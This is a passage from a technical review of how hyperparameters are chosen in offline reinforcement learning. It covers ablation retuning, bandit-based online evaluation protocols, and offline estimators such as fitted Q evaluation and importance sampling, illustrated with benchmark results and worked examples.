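They recorded each task's role in the search, so they can split the 50 scored tasks by role. They reran FAC, GFP and DriftQL, three recent competing methods, themselves.

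| Role of the tasks in tuning ReBRAC-v2 | Tasks | ReBRAC-v2 | FAC | GFP | DriftQL | Lead over best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe and coefficients | 6 | 63.9 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Coefficients only | 4 | 98.1 | 79.1 | 72.1 | 64.3 | 19.0 |
| None | 40 | 74.1 | 50.0 | 52.3 | 54.2 | 19.9 |

The averages in the ReBRAC-v2 column don't show whether tuning helped or hurt, because the groups of tasks also differ in difficulty. ReBRAC-v2 scores ten points lower on the six most heavily tuned tasks than on the 40 untouched ones, and higher on the four tasks in the second row. But the rival methods also score low on the six and high on the four, although they had no part in this search. On 185 further OGBench tasks ReBRAC-v2 averages 40.6, but none of the rivals has a full set of scores there for comparison.

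The lead over a rival is more informative, because both methods are tested on the same tasks and most of the difference in difficulty cancels out. Some of it remains, since FAC scores 79.1 out of 100 on the four easy tasks and no method could lead it by more than 20.9 points there. The best rival also changes from row to row, so following one rival at a time is safer. Averaged over the ten tasks used in some part of tuning, ReBRAC-v2 leads FAC by 26.9 points, GFP by 26.2 and DriftQL by 32.8. On the 40 tasks not used in tuning, the leads are 24.1, 21.8 and 19.9.

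All three leads shrink, by about 3, 4 and 13 points, but most of the advantage remains. We would expect some shrinkage if the settings fit the tuning tasks a little too well, although the default tasks may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to tuning.

However, the 40 tasks share recordings with the tuning tasks, so they are not fully independent, and a pair of coefficients that suits one goal will probably suit another. The split is good evidence that the settings carry over to new goals, but much weaker evidence that they carry over to new data.

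Sixteen of the 40 tasks belong to four families that the recipe search did not use. On these 16, ReBRAC-v2 averages 93.5 and FAC averages 79.8. These tasks are a better test of the recipe, but the coefficients still came from the default tasks of the same families. The D4RL results have the same limitation, although the unchanged recipe gave the highest averages in the main comparison on the ant mazes and the robot hand. Tarasov and Katzschmann tuned the coefficients separately for every dataset they scored, so they have no result for the recipe with coefficients chosen on other datasets.

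A large search does not guarantee success even on the tasks it includes. In one of the six development tasks, a robot arm has to move two cubes. ReBRAC-v2 averages 8.3 on that task family, below the original ReBRAC's 12.2 and far below GFP's 40.1. Tarasov and Katzschmann found that removing some parts of the critic improves results there but lowers the overall average, and they have no firm explanation.

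It is harder to tell whether the search was equal. Tarasov and Katzschmann ran the three rivals with their developers' released code and settings. GFP's released settings for OGBench contain five values of each of two coefficients, or 25 possible pairs, and they also vary the batch size, the discount factor and other choices from task to task. So the rivals were not running on careless defaults. But the number of values tried and rejected is unknown, so a reader can't tell whether any rival had a search comparable to 576 proposals.

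The reruns also show why poor disclosure is a problem. FAC's developers reported an average of 60.3 on the 50 tasks, but the rerun gave 50.2. Their paper doesn't explain clearly how they chose checkpoints, and Tarasov and Katzschmann can't say whether checkpoint selection, the software or something else explains the ten-point gap. On D4RL's ant mazes, FAC's published score of 90.5 would put it just ahead of ReBRAC-v2 at 90.2, but its rerun score of 85.3 puts it behind.

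Even the record for ReBRAC-v2 is incomplete. Tarasov and Katzschmann fixed several settings in preliminary experiments before the counted search began, and they don't report how many of these experiments they ran. For some of the additional OGBench datasets, they extended the coefficient grid and recorded only the winning values. Ghanem and Ghogho's record is also incomplete, because they list 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 as the values tried for one weight but then use 1.0 on the puzzle.

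### Ablations need retuning too

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to find out how much that part contributes. Researchers usually keep all the other settings fixed as an experimental control, but this means they test the reduced version with hyperparameters tuned for the complete method.

ReBRAC-v2's distance penalty adds the squared and the absolute distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. If the two differ by 0.5 in a single action dimension, the slope of *x*² + |*x*| is 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2, and the slope of |*x*| alone is 1. Deleting the squared term while keeping its coefficient therefore halves the pull towards the data. If the score then drops, the squared term may have been valuable, or the policy may just need a larger coefficient.

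Tarasov and Katzschmann tested this by retuning the coefficients for four reduced versions of their cloning objective. They chose the settings with four seeds and evaluated them with five new ones. The scores are averages over the six development tasks.

| Terms kept in the cloning objective | Original coefficients | Retuned coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, squared and absolute distance (full method) | 63.7 | – |
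| Squared and absolute distance | 53.9 | 57.7 |
| Likelihood and squared distance | 51.7 | 57.4 |
| Likelihood and absolute distance | 49.1 | 59.7 |
| Likelihood only | 7.4 | 18.7 |

With the original coefficients, dropping the squared distance appears to lower performance by 14.6 points. After retuning, the drop is 4.0 points, so nearly three quarters of the apparent damage came from a badly set coefficient. Most of the recovery happened in one humanoid maze, where the score rose from 38.0 to 90.8. Retuning also moves the version without the squared distance from third to first among the reduced versions. The likelihood-only version stays far behind even after retuning, so the distance penalty seems to matter a great deal.

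The remaining four points are uncertain too. All the other settings still came from tuning the full method, which favours it. The scores are also noisy. On the puzzle task, the version without the squared distance has a standard deviation of 32 points across its five seeds. Tarasov and Katzschmann don't claim that the difference is statistically significant.

Their optimiser ablation is an even clearer warning. Replacing the chosen optimiser, Kron, with the standard AdamW lowers the average from 63.7 to 22.2, but this measures how badly AdamW works with settings chosen for Kron. The Bayesian search had already found competitive runs with AdamW, using different values for the other hyperparameters. Anyone who saw only the two averages would wrongly conclude that the method depends on Kron.

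The same doubt applies to conclusions about why a method works. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar, 2026) studies critics that start from a random number and refine it into a value estimate over several steps. It compares training such a critic on the expected return with training it on the whole distribution of returns, using the same architecture and hyperparameters. Training on the expected return gives a success rate of 52% in a large humanoid maze and 86% in a giant ant maze, compared with 30% and 74% for training on the distribution. The two versions tie on two other tasks.

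Agrawalla and colleagues conclude that modelling the distribution doesn't explain the success of these critics. This is reasonable, because the critics do well without it, and retuning the distributional version wouldn't change that. They also suggest that modelling the distribution can reduce performance, which is less certain. The distributional version used the settings from the non-distributional one, and it may well need different settings because its value estimates vary much more.

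Retuning takes a lot of compute. The four reduced objectives took 1,152 runs for selection and 120 for the final measurement. But those runs are hard to avoid if the simulator is used to compare ideas at their best. A researcher who tunes the full method but not its ablations gives the full method an advantage, just as leaving a rival method untuned would.

### What a user without a simulator gets

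The obvious objection is still that no hospital could repeat such a search. A user with an accurate simulator could, but they could also train a policy directly in the simulator and would then have much less need for offline learning.

Part of the reply is that users don't have to repeat the search. Tarasov and Katzschmann describe the 576 proposals as shared work that only has to be done once. The network, optimiser and training schedule they found stayed the same for every dataset they scored, and a user can adopt them as defaults. Defaults like these would need to be tested on very different data, but in principle the search could help people who could never run it.

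The reply works less well for the two coefficients, which have no single recommended value. The weight on the distance penalty is 0.03 in the giant ant maze and 1.0 for moving a single cube, a 33-fold difference. The weight on likelihood varies by a factor of 100. A poor choice can greatly reduce performance. In the humanoid maze, changing only the coefficients moved the score of a reduced version of the method by more than 50 points. The user therefore gets most of the recipe but still has to make the hardest choice without the simulator.

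Defenders of tuning in the simulator can treat hyperparameter selection as a separate problem, one the benchmark was never supposed to solve, only if all methods are about equally easy to configure. Suppose method A scores 80 with one of its 16 configurations and 20 with the others, while method B scores 75 with all 16. Tuning in the simulator ranks A first, but a user who picks a configuration at random gets 23.75 on average from A and 75 from B. Even perfect selection would put A only five points ahead of B, while a poor choice would put it 55 behind. Researchers who tune in the simulator already have all 16 scores for each method, so they could report them all and let readers see the difference.

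## The case for counting every online evaluation

Many users can try a few policies before committing to one, and the better method for them depends on how many they can try. In the last example, method A scores 80 with one of its 16 configurations and 20 with the rest, while method B always scores 75. A user who tests four of A's configurations and keeps the best gets 35 on average. A overtakes B only when the user can test at least 15 of the 16. Plotting performance against the number of trials, instead of reporting one number per method, shows this and lets readers look up the point that fits their own situation.

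Limited trials are realistic in some fields. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) mentions robotics, where a lab can test a small subset of its policies on real hardware, and recommender systems, where a company can run an A/B test on a small share of its users. In their talk slides, Jackson and colleagues list two conditions for offline RL: a large non-expert dataset and limited interaction with the environment. They want researchers to count that interaction, and they present a protocol for doing so in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2025).

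### Four settings, and what counts as a method

Jackson and colleagues argue that offline RL papers are hard to compare partly because the term "offline RL" is used for different problems. They distinguish four settings.

| Setting | Trained offline | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | One policy | No interaction | No changes |
| Selection before deployment | Several policies | A limited number of trials to choose one | No changes |
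| Selection after deployment | Several policies | No interaction | Switching between policies according to results |
| Offline-to-online | One policy | Limited interaction | Further training on new data |

Selecting hyperparameters can involve the same trials before and after deployment, but different people bear the consequences of failure. When a robot drops a box in a test hall, the developer loses some time, but after deployment the box belongs to a customer.

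According to Jackson and colleagues, most published work implicitly belongs to the second setting, but without a stated limit on the number of trials. Researchers also tend to assume that each trial gives a policy's true score, though measuring that score can take hundreds of episodes.

The second part of their proposal defines a method more strictly, as an algorithm plus a range for each hyperparameter that must stay the same for every dataset. Under this definition, a researcher who tunes over one range for mazes and another for walking robots has proposed two methods. The range for TD3+BC's coefficient on *Q* is 1 to 4, and the range for ReBRAC's weight on cloning in the policy's loss is 0.0005 to 1.

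Because settings are drawn at random from a range, the width of that range affects the benchmark score. A wide range is more likely to contain a good setting for any given dataset, but a user with few trials will often draw a bad one. TD3+BC, for example, does worse on some tasks at either end of its range, so some random draws will perform poorly on those tasks. The conventional score doesn't reflect this risk because it uses only the best setting.

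### The protocol step by step

The protocol measures performance in the second setting, and its unit is the single episode:

1. Draw 20 configurations at random from the method's range and train a policy with each, using random seeds.
2. Run every policy for a large number of episodes and store each return. A policy's average return serves as its true score.
3. Draw 8 of the 20 policies.
4. Let a bandit algorithm decide which of the 8 to run next. To "run" a policy, draw one of its stored returns.
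5. After each episode, record the true score of the policy that currently looks best.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 500 times and average the recorded scores at each number of episodes.

Only the first two steps need a simulator. After that, the policies can be deleted, because the remaining steps simulate many users tuning the same method, which takes little compute.

A bandit algorithm is a rule for dividing trials among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. The default here is an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) bandit. It first runs each policy once. Then it gives each policy an optimistic score and runs the one with the highest. A common form of the score is

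$$U_k=\bar r_k+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_k}}$$

where $\bar r_k$ is policy *k*'s average return so far, *n*ₖ is the number of episodes it has run, and *t* is the total number of episodes for all policies. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as a policy gets more episodes. The constant *c* sets how much the bandit explores. The bonus affects only which policy runs next. When the trials end, the user takes the policy with the highest plain average.

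Suppose policy A returns 70 in every episode and policy B returns 66. Policy C returns 80 in 60% of episodes but falls over in the rest and returns 5, so its true score is 50. With *c* = 20, one possible run goes as follows.

| Episode | Policy run | Return | Average of A | Average of B | Average of C | Looks best | Score recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 70 | 70 | – | – | A | 70 |
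| 2 | B | 66 | 70 | 66 | – | A | 70 |
| 3 | C | 80 | 70 | 66 | 80 | C | 50 |
| 4 | C | 5 | 70 | 66 | 42.5 | A | 70 |
| 5 | A | 70 | 70 | 66 | 42.5 | A | 70 |
| 6 | B | 66 | 70 | 66 | 42.5 | A | 70 |

Before the fourth episode, all three policies have the same bonus, so the bandit runs C, which has the highest average, and this time C falls. Before the fifth, the optimistic scores are 93.5 for A, 89.5 for B and 59.2 for C, so the bandit runs A again. That shrinks A's bonus and puts B ahead, 91.4 to 87.9, before the sixth.

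The third row records 50, not 80, because the protocol scores the chosen policy by its true quality. A lucky episode can therefore mislead the simulated user, but it can't raise the reported score. This removes the selection bias from noisy test episodes.

### Distractor policies

The expected score in this example, averaged over every order of the first three episodes and every outcome for C, is 62.0 after one episode, 61.5 after two, 58.0 after three, 62.8 after four and 65.7 after five. The user's choice gets worse until the third episode, then improves. After one episode, the user has seen only one policy, which is C a third of the time. After three, C looks best whenever it didn't fall, which is 60% of the time. With enough episodes, the score approaches 70.

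Jackson and colleagues found such dips in real curves and traced them to what they call distractor policies. They ranked many ReBRAC policies trained on the medium Hopper data and found a cluster with mediocre average returns whose best episodes beat those of consistently better policies. As the bandit ran each policy for its first episode, it became more likely to prefer a distractor.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's expected-best curve can't fall as the budget grows, because it assumes that each trial reveals the policy's score accurately. Their budget counts policies rather than episodes. In the NeoRL results they reanalysed, each policy had run for 1,000 episodes, so a budget of eight meant 8,000 episodes. The example settings in *Unifloral*, the code release by Jackson, Berdica and Liesen (2025), allow 200 episodes for eight policies, or 25 each on average. With so few episodes, a policy can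 look best by luck, which the older curve doesn't account for.

Adding candidates deepens the dip because each new policy is another chance for a fluke, and the bandit takes longer to return to the policy that produced it. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of candidates based on how many episodes are available, which goes against the habit of training as many configurations as the computers allow.

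### Ten algorithms on nine datasets

Jackson and colleagues applied the protocol to behaviour cloning, six other algorithms that learn without a model of the environment, and three that learn such a model and use it to generate extra training data. Of the nine D4RL datasets, three are of walking robots, three of a robot hand turning a pen, two of mazes and one of a robot arm in a kitchen.

No algorithm did well on every dataset. ReBRAC had the top score at some number of episodes on five of the nine datasets, and IQL on four. This criterion is generous, since a method that leads briefly counts as much as one that leads throughout. Both also did worse than rival methods on other datasets. Jackson and colleagues recommend the two as baselines for future work, which is a weaker claim than calling either the best method.

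The clearest result is that the three model-based algorithms, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, did poorly outside locomotion tasks. There, none of them ranked above sixth of ten at any number of episodes, and none beat behaviour cloning. Their original papers had tested them only on locomotion, so readers could not have seen the problem. Even on locomotion, their results are erratic. In a separate check with five seeds, MOPO averaged 72.8 on the medium HalfCheetah data, ahead of ReBRAC's 65.6. On the medium Hopper data it averaged 46.6 with a standard deviation of 51.1, while ReBRAC averaged 101.8.

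Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found behaviour cloning hard to beat on small online evaluation budgets. The newer comparison includes stronger algorithms, but behaviour cloning still beats three published algorithms at every budget on six of the nine datasets.

### Evaluations that the budget leaves out

The horizontal axis counts the episodes a user would need after receiving the method, but not those used to design it. Jackson and colleagues took each hyperparameter range from the algorithm's original paper, or combined the ranges where there were several. Researchers had chosen those ranges after running policies in the same simulators, so a range of 1 to 4 for TD3+BC already excludes the values that earlier experiments had ruled out.

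How much this matters probably differs between methods. Of the ten, only ReBRAC has an original paper that covered all five task families in the nine datasets. IQL's paper covered four, and the model-based papers covered one. The methods rank roughly by how widely their inventors had tested them, though this isn't the whole explanation, since CQL's paper covered the same four families as IQL's and CQL is not among the leaders. But a method's hyperparameter range may fit these datasets because its inventors tuned it on them, and distinguishing that from a method that is easy to tune would require testing in new environments, because the curve can't show the difference.

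The fixed-range rule can also put a method at a disadvantage. ReBRAC needed a discount factor of 0.999 on one family of mazes, but Jackson and colleagues include only 0.99 in its range. This is fair under their definition, because a user with a new task wouldn't know which value to choose. But a sensible researcher would include both values, and ReBRAC's curve might then look different.

The same problem affects TD3-AWR, the new algorithm that Jackson and colleagues built from their results. It combines ReBRAC with IQL's way of weighting the recorded actions. Its curve lies above ReBRAC's throughout on six of the nine datasets and below it on one, and it beats IQL throughout on seven. It does so despite a wider search range than ReBRAC's, which should be a disadvantage with few episodes. But Jackson and colleagues chose to combine these two methods because they had done best on these nine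 datasets, and then tested the combination on the same nine. They counted each simulated user's trials but not the earlier comparison that led them to combine the methods.

Other choices in the protocol also change the curve. If the three policies above run in a fixed rotation (A, B, C, A, B and so on) instead of being chosen by the bandit, the expected score stays at 58.0 from the third episode to the fifth, because C doesn't run again until the sixth. The UCB bandit reaches 65.7 by the fifth. The policies are the same, so the tuning rule alone accounts for the difference of almost eight points. Jackson and colleagues allow the tuning rule to be part of the method, in which case researchers should name it along with the score.

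When each draw takes 8 of 20 policies, the curve starts at the average of all 20, because with one episode the user gets whichever policy ran. As episodes increase, the curve approaches the expected best of 8, which is lower than the best of 20 because 60% of draws omit the top policy. A method with one excellent configuration in 20 therefore ends up lower than in a conventional table. Drawing more policies would raise the right-hand end and deepen the early dip. Jackson and colleagues encourage others to try numbers other than 8. A real user would choose the number to suit the budget, so curves for several numbers of policies would be more informative than one.

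The printed confidence intervals cover variation over 500 simulated users, but all 500 draw from the same 20 trained policies. Simulating 5,000 users would make the intervals much narrower without showing whether another 20 policies would give the same curve. Testing that requires training more policies.

### Choosing which policy to try next

The UCB bandit starts with no information about the policies, although the user has a dataset of recorded behaviour. It also doesn't use the results of running one policy to estimate the score of another, even if the two behave almost identically. Konyushkova and colleagues at DeepMind had addressed both weaknesses in 2021. They measured success by simple regret, the gap between the true score of the best candidate and that of the chosen one.

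The procedure starts with an off-policy estimate of each policy's return and treats it as a noisy measurement to be averaged with the returns from online episodes, giving more weight to more reliable measurements. If the estimate is 60 with a standard error of 10, and four episodes average 80 with the same standard error, the two count equally and the combined figure is 70. More episodes would move it closer to the online average.

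A Gaussian process then shares this information between policies. It is a statistical model that treats the unknown scores as correlated, so a good result for one policy raises the estimates for similar ones. Konyushkova and colleagues compare the actions two policies would take in the same recorded states and write the covariance of their scores as

$$\mathcal{K}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\sigma^2\,e^{-\bar d(\pi_1,\pi_2)/\ell}$$

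Here $\bar d$ is the average distance between the actions, σ² is the variance of the scores, and ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical policies have a correlation of 1, and policies a distance ℓ apart have a correlation of 0.37. An upper-confidence-bound rule uses the model's averages and uncertainties to choose the next policy to run.

The experiments covered nine simulated control tasks, four robot-arm tasks and three Atari games, with 50 candidate policies for each control task and 200 for each of the others. On the arm tasks, the procedure cut the regret of the purely offline choice by more than half within 100 episodes. Running policies in equal shares, without the recorded data, did worse than the offline choice at every budget tried. This isn't surprising, since 100 episodes leave at least half of 200 policies untested, but it shows that a small number of online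 episodes can be less useful than a good offline estimate.

Using the similarity between policies also helps when there are many candidates. With 25 policies, dividing the episodes equally worked nearly as well as the full procedure after 100 episodes. With 200 policies, equal division did far worse than the full procedure, which performed about as well as before. The extra policies were mostly variations on the existing ones, so there was little more to learn from them.

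The procedure depends on the quality of the offline estimates. Some estimators gave rankings that were negatively correlated with the true ones, and with 50 episodes the user would have done better to ignore them. Trials on real hardware are also still expensive. When Konyushkova and colleagues chose among 20 policies for a robot arm that stacks objects, the offline estimates already ranked the policies very well. Their procedure needed somewhat under 200 evaluations to do better, and each evaluation took five stacking attempts, one for each group of objects. They also assumed that a safety controller would stop dangerous behaviour, so the method does nothing to avoid harmful trials.

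*Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (2025) applies the same idea to model-based methods. Its candidates are learned models of the environment, and it scores each one by running the policy trained on that model. On simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, about 20 to 50 episodes were enough for significant improvement.

### Testing or further training

Online episodes can also serve as new training data, so a user with a fixed budget of episodes must divide it between finding a good policy and improving one. In *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*, Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of dividing the budget. They trained 16 policies on each of 16 walking-robot datasets, using four algorithms with four settings each. A score of 100 means the best policy reachable with that budget in hindsight.

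| Use of the online budget | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None; choose from recorded data | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Test all 16 policies and keep the best | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Fine-tune the policy chosen from recorded data | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Switch between policies, testing and fine-tuning | 85.0 | 82.6 |

A larger budget raises the standard that counts as 100, so three of the four scores are slightly lower in the second column. Fine-tuning a single policy still gains 18 points from the longer training.

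Testing accounts for most of the gain. With the smaller budget, each policy gets 10,000 steps, or at least ten episodes, which is enough to come within half a point of the best of the 16. Fine-tuning a badly chosen policy is much less effective and can do harm. On one Walker2d dataset, the policy chosen from recorded data scored 22.7 before fine-tuning and 6.1 after, while the best of the 16 scored 100 without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did better on the random Hopper data, where it brought the policy chosen from recorded data to 57.6, while the best of the 16 scored only 3.8 without fine-tuning.

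The adaptive procedure forecasts each policy's progress from its recent scores and continues with the one with the highest optimistic forecast. With the smaller budget, it scores 6.5 points higher than pure testing overall. The gain averages 18 points on Hopper but is under one point on Walker2d, where it disappears with the larger budget.

A larger follow-up, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026), gave each task a budget of a million steps. The adaptive procedure averaged 82.3, compared with 64.3 for fine-tuning one random policy and 63.1 for dividing the budget equally. It performed poorly on Swimmer and Ant, where policies can go a long time without improving. When that happens, the procedure keeps switching policies to find one that improves, and may use up the whole budget.

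A million steps is as much data as most of the walking-robot datasets contain, so a user who can collect that much could double the dataset. The reason for counting evaluations is that some users can run only a few cautious trials, and even the 160,000 steps of the earlier study amount to at least 160 full episodes.

Researchers who agree that online evaluations should be counted disagree about whether users should have to run any. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026) object to the online evaluation that the Clean Slate protocol's bandit requires, and choose hyperparameters from the recorded data alone. Two of them also worked on Clean Slate.

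## The case for choosing hyperparameters from the data alone

A hospital that wants to learn a treatment policy from its records can't compare even two candidates by trying them on patients. It must produce a single policy from its dataset. If the environment can't be used, then every step from the dataset to that policy is part of the method, including the choice of hyperparameters, and must rely on recorded data. Fellows and colleagues take this position. Researchers may still run the chosen policy in a simulator to measure how good the choice was, but they may not then choose again.

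When hyperparameters are chosen from the data alone, a method's score also depends on how well its configuration can be chosen without testing it in the environment. In the earlier example, method A scores 80 with one configuration and 20 with the rest. If an offline rule finds the good one with probability *p*, A's expected score is 20 + 60*p*, which beats method B's constant 75 only when *p* is above about 0.92. Whether anyone can choose configurations well this way is an empirical question.

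### The critic's own estimate

Most offline RL methods train a critic, the network that estimates *Q*, so a value estimate for each finished policy is already available. It is the average over the *m* starting states in the recordings:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}Q\big(s_0^{(i)},\pi(s_0^{(i)})\big)$$

The user picks the configuration with the highest estimate, but the policy was trained to favor actions with high values under the same *Q* that produces the estimate. In the steering example, a configuration with a large α keeps steering gently, which earns 50 and has an estimate of about 50. One with a small α switches to the hard turn, which earns 20 but has an estimate of 90. The user therefore picks the worse policy, because its training exploited the error in *Q*.

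Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that critics overestimated the return on all ten simulated tasks in the study. In extreme cases, on humanoid tasks, the critics' estimates ranked one algorithm's policies best when they were actually the worst.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a new critic for a policy that no longer changes:

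1. Freeze the finished policy π and start a new network *Q*.
2. Draw a batch of transitions (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*) from the dataset.
3. Compute the target *r* + γ*Q*(*s′*, π(*s′*)) for each and move *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then average *Q* over the recorded starting states as before.

The target is the same as in ordinary training, but the policy is frozen, so it can't move towards actions whose values the new network happens to overestimate. The new estimate for the hard turn might be 90 or 10, and nothing in the procedure pushes it towards 90.

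FQE's estimate of what follows a hard turn is still a guess, since no recording shows one. Choosing policies by their FQE estimates also reintroduces selection bias, because a user who evaluates 256 policies and takes the one with the highest estimate will tend to take one that FQE overestimates.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling avoids value functions altogether. It reweights the recorded returns, so that episodes which the new policy would often produce count for more:

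$$\hat J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here *G*ᵢ is the return of recording *i*, β is the behaviour policy, and each fraction compares how likely the two policies are to take the recorded action. The estimate is unbiased if β is known and has a nonzero probability of taking any action that π might take.

Importance sampling can become unreliable because it multiplies together one probability ratio for each step. Suppose there are two actions, the behaviour policy picks each half the time, and the new policy picks the first with probability 0.9. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. After ten steps, a recording with five of each action has a weight of 0.006, while one with ten first actions has a weight of 357. Only about one recording in a thousand has ten first actions, so an estimate from a thousand recordings can change greatly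 depending on whether the dataset contains none, one or two of them. The problem is worse in longer episodes, such as the 400-step robot-arm episodes that Paine and colleagues used.

Capping or normalising the weights makes the estimate steadier but biased. When actions are continuous, such as joint speeds, the probabilities are hard to work with, and a deterministic policy will almost never choose exactly the recorded action.

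Newer estimators replace the product with a single ratio *w*(*s*, *a*), which compares how often the new policy and the dataset visit a state and action. The discounted return is the average of *w* times the reward over the data, divided by 1 − γ. This removes the exploding product, but *w* has to be estimated, for example with DualDICE. Doubly robust estimators combine weights with a value function so that each can correct the other's errors, but this helps little when both are inaccurate.

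### Bellman error

A correct value function satisfies the Bellman equation: the value now equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The Bellman error is the amount by which a critic violates it:

$$\text{error}(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))\mid s,a\big]$$

Choosing the configuration whose critic has the smallest error can select a bad policy, because the error measures how accurate the critic is, not how well the policy performs. If a policy crashes the car every time and its critic predicts exactly that, the error is zero.

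Even as a test of critics, the error is hard to compute. The expectation covers everything that could have followed, while a recording contains one outcome. Using that outcome gives the temporal-difference (TD) error, and squaring it causes trouble. As van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, set out, the average squared TD error equals the average squared Bellman error plus a variance:

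$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}(Q)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bellman}}(Q)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))\mid s,a)\big]$$

The variance depends on *Q*, so a critic can lower its score by giving different outcomes similar values. Suppose state S leads with equal probability to A, where the episode ends with a reward of 100, or to B, where it ends with no reward. With γ = 0.9, the true value of S is 45.

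| Critic | Value of S | Value of A | Value of B | Mean squared TD error | Mean squared Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 100 | 0 | 1,012.5 | 0 |
| Wrong | 45 | 78 | 22 | 559.5 | 242 |

The wrong critic's TD error is only slightly more than half that of the correct one. An unbiased estimate of the Bellman error requires two independent outcomes from the same state and action, which data from continuous environments almost never contain. The alternative is to fit a separate regression for each candidate, but that regression has its own hyperparameters.

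### A learned model as a stand-in simulator

The last option is to learn the simulator. A model $\hat P$ predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, and the user runs each candidate policy inside it:

$$\hat J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad a_t=\pi(s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

A learned dynamics model has an advantage over other tools for offline policy evaluation, because predicting the next state is an ordinary supervised problem. The state that followed a recorded action is the right answer regardless of which policy is evaluated later, so held-out recordings can serve as a validation set. But they only test the model on recorded actions, and the candidate policies take other actions.

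Small errors also accumulate. Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues (2022), in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, prove a bound for an agent that runs for *T* steps:

$$|V-\hat V|\le \varepsilon_r T+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon_p\,r_{\max}T^2$$

where ε_r is the largest error in the reward, ε_p the largest error in the next-state probabilities, and *r*_max the largest reward. With perfect rewards, *r*_max = 1, ε_p = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the estimate could be off by 500 when the highest possible total is 1,000. This is a worst case, and errors shared by all candidates leave their order unchanged. It does show how accurate a model has to be before anyone can guarantee much.

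### Ranking 2,560 policies

Paine and colleagues tested how well some of these tools rank trained policies. Their ten tasks ranged from simple control problems to a robot arm and a humanoid that sees through its own camera. On each task they trained 256 policies: 64 with behaviour cloning, 128 with CRR, which imitates the recorded actions but favours those with high estimated value, and 64 with D4PG, which maximises the critic's value estimate without any constraint to keep the policy close to the data. The policies varied in network size, learning rate and length of training. They ran each policy for 100 episodes to measure its true value.

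The best combination was FQE with the average value of the starting states. For cloning and CRR, its ranking correlated above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks. The critic from training did worse throughout, though it was still useful for those two algorithms on the easier tasks. Averaging values over all recorded states was slightly worse than using only the starting states, and the average TD error did poorly. Another statistic compared the values of actions in successful episodes with those of all actions. Paine and colleagues tried several definitions of success and kept the best, which no offline user could do. Even so, this statistic ranked policies less accurately than the starting values did.

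D4PG's policies were harder to evaluate. On the humanoid tasks, even FQE ranked them badly and overestimated their values considerably, which also spoiled the ranking of all 256 policies together. The data were therefore useful for choosing among cautious policies but much less useful for deciding whether to be cautious at all, which is what α controls.

Paine and colleagues measured a user's loss, or regret, as the gap in performance between the best of all candidate policies and the best of the five with the highest estimates. For cloning and CRR this regret was often close to zero, and usually far below that of the median policy. These results are encouraging, but finding the best of five policies requires running all five. The measure therefore suits a user who can test a few policies online, and a hospital that has to deploy the top-ranked policy without testing it first could lose more.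 The median is also a weak baseline, since sensible default settings would probably beat it.

### Evaluators have hyperparameters too

FQE trains a neural network, so somebody has to choose its size, learning rate and length of training. Comparing FQE's estimates with true returns to make those choices would mean using the simulator again. Making them from the data alone requires another method to evaluate FQE, and that method may have settings of its own.

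Fellows and colleagues object that Paine's approach needs online tuning for this reason, which slightly overstates what was done in the experiment. Paine and colleagues used the default settings of an existing CRR implementation on all ten tasks. They varied only the length of FQE's training, on the simpler control tasks, and found that it made little difference except on one task, where the estimates for D4PG eventually diverged. But default settings usually come from earlier experiments in simulators, and Paine and colleagues themselves call tuning FQE an open problem.

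In 2025 Pai Liu and colleagues introduced LSTD-Tournament, named after least-squares temporal-difference learning. It uses held-out transitions and aims to pick the most accurate of several estimates, *Q*₁ to *Q*_K, of a given policy's value function. They also introduced a benchmark for comparing such selectors, which varies the gravity and noise of the simulated Hopper. Each case includes recorded transitions, 5 or 15 ready-made candidates, and reference values for checking the choice. Every selector gets the same candidates, so differences in the results come from the selectors rather than from how well the networks were trained.

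These selectors avoid squaring the TD error. They multiply it by a test function *f*(*s*, *a*) and then average. For the correct value function the expected average is zero whatever *f* is, because the noise in the outcomes cancels. LSTD-Tournament uses the candidates themselves as test functions. Van der Laan and colleagues use the differences between candidates, and compute

$$M_{ij}=\Big|\operatorname{avg}\big[(Q_i-Q_j)(s,a)\cdot\big(Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma\,Q_i(s',\pi(s'))\big)\big]\Big|$$

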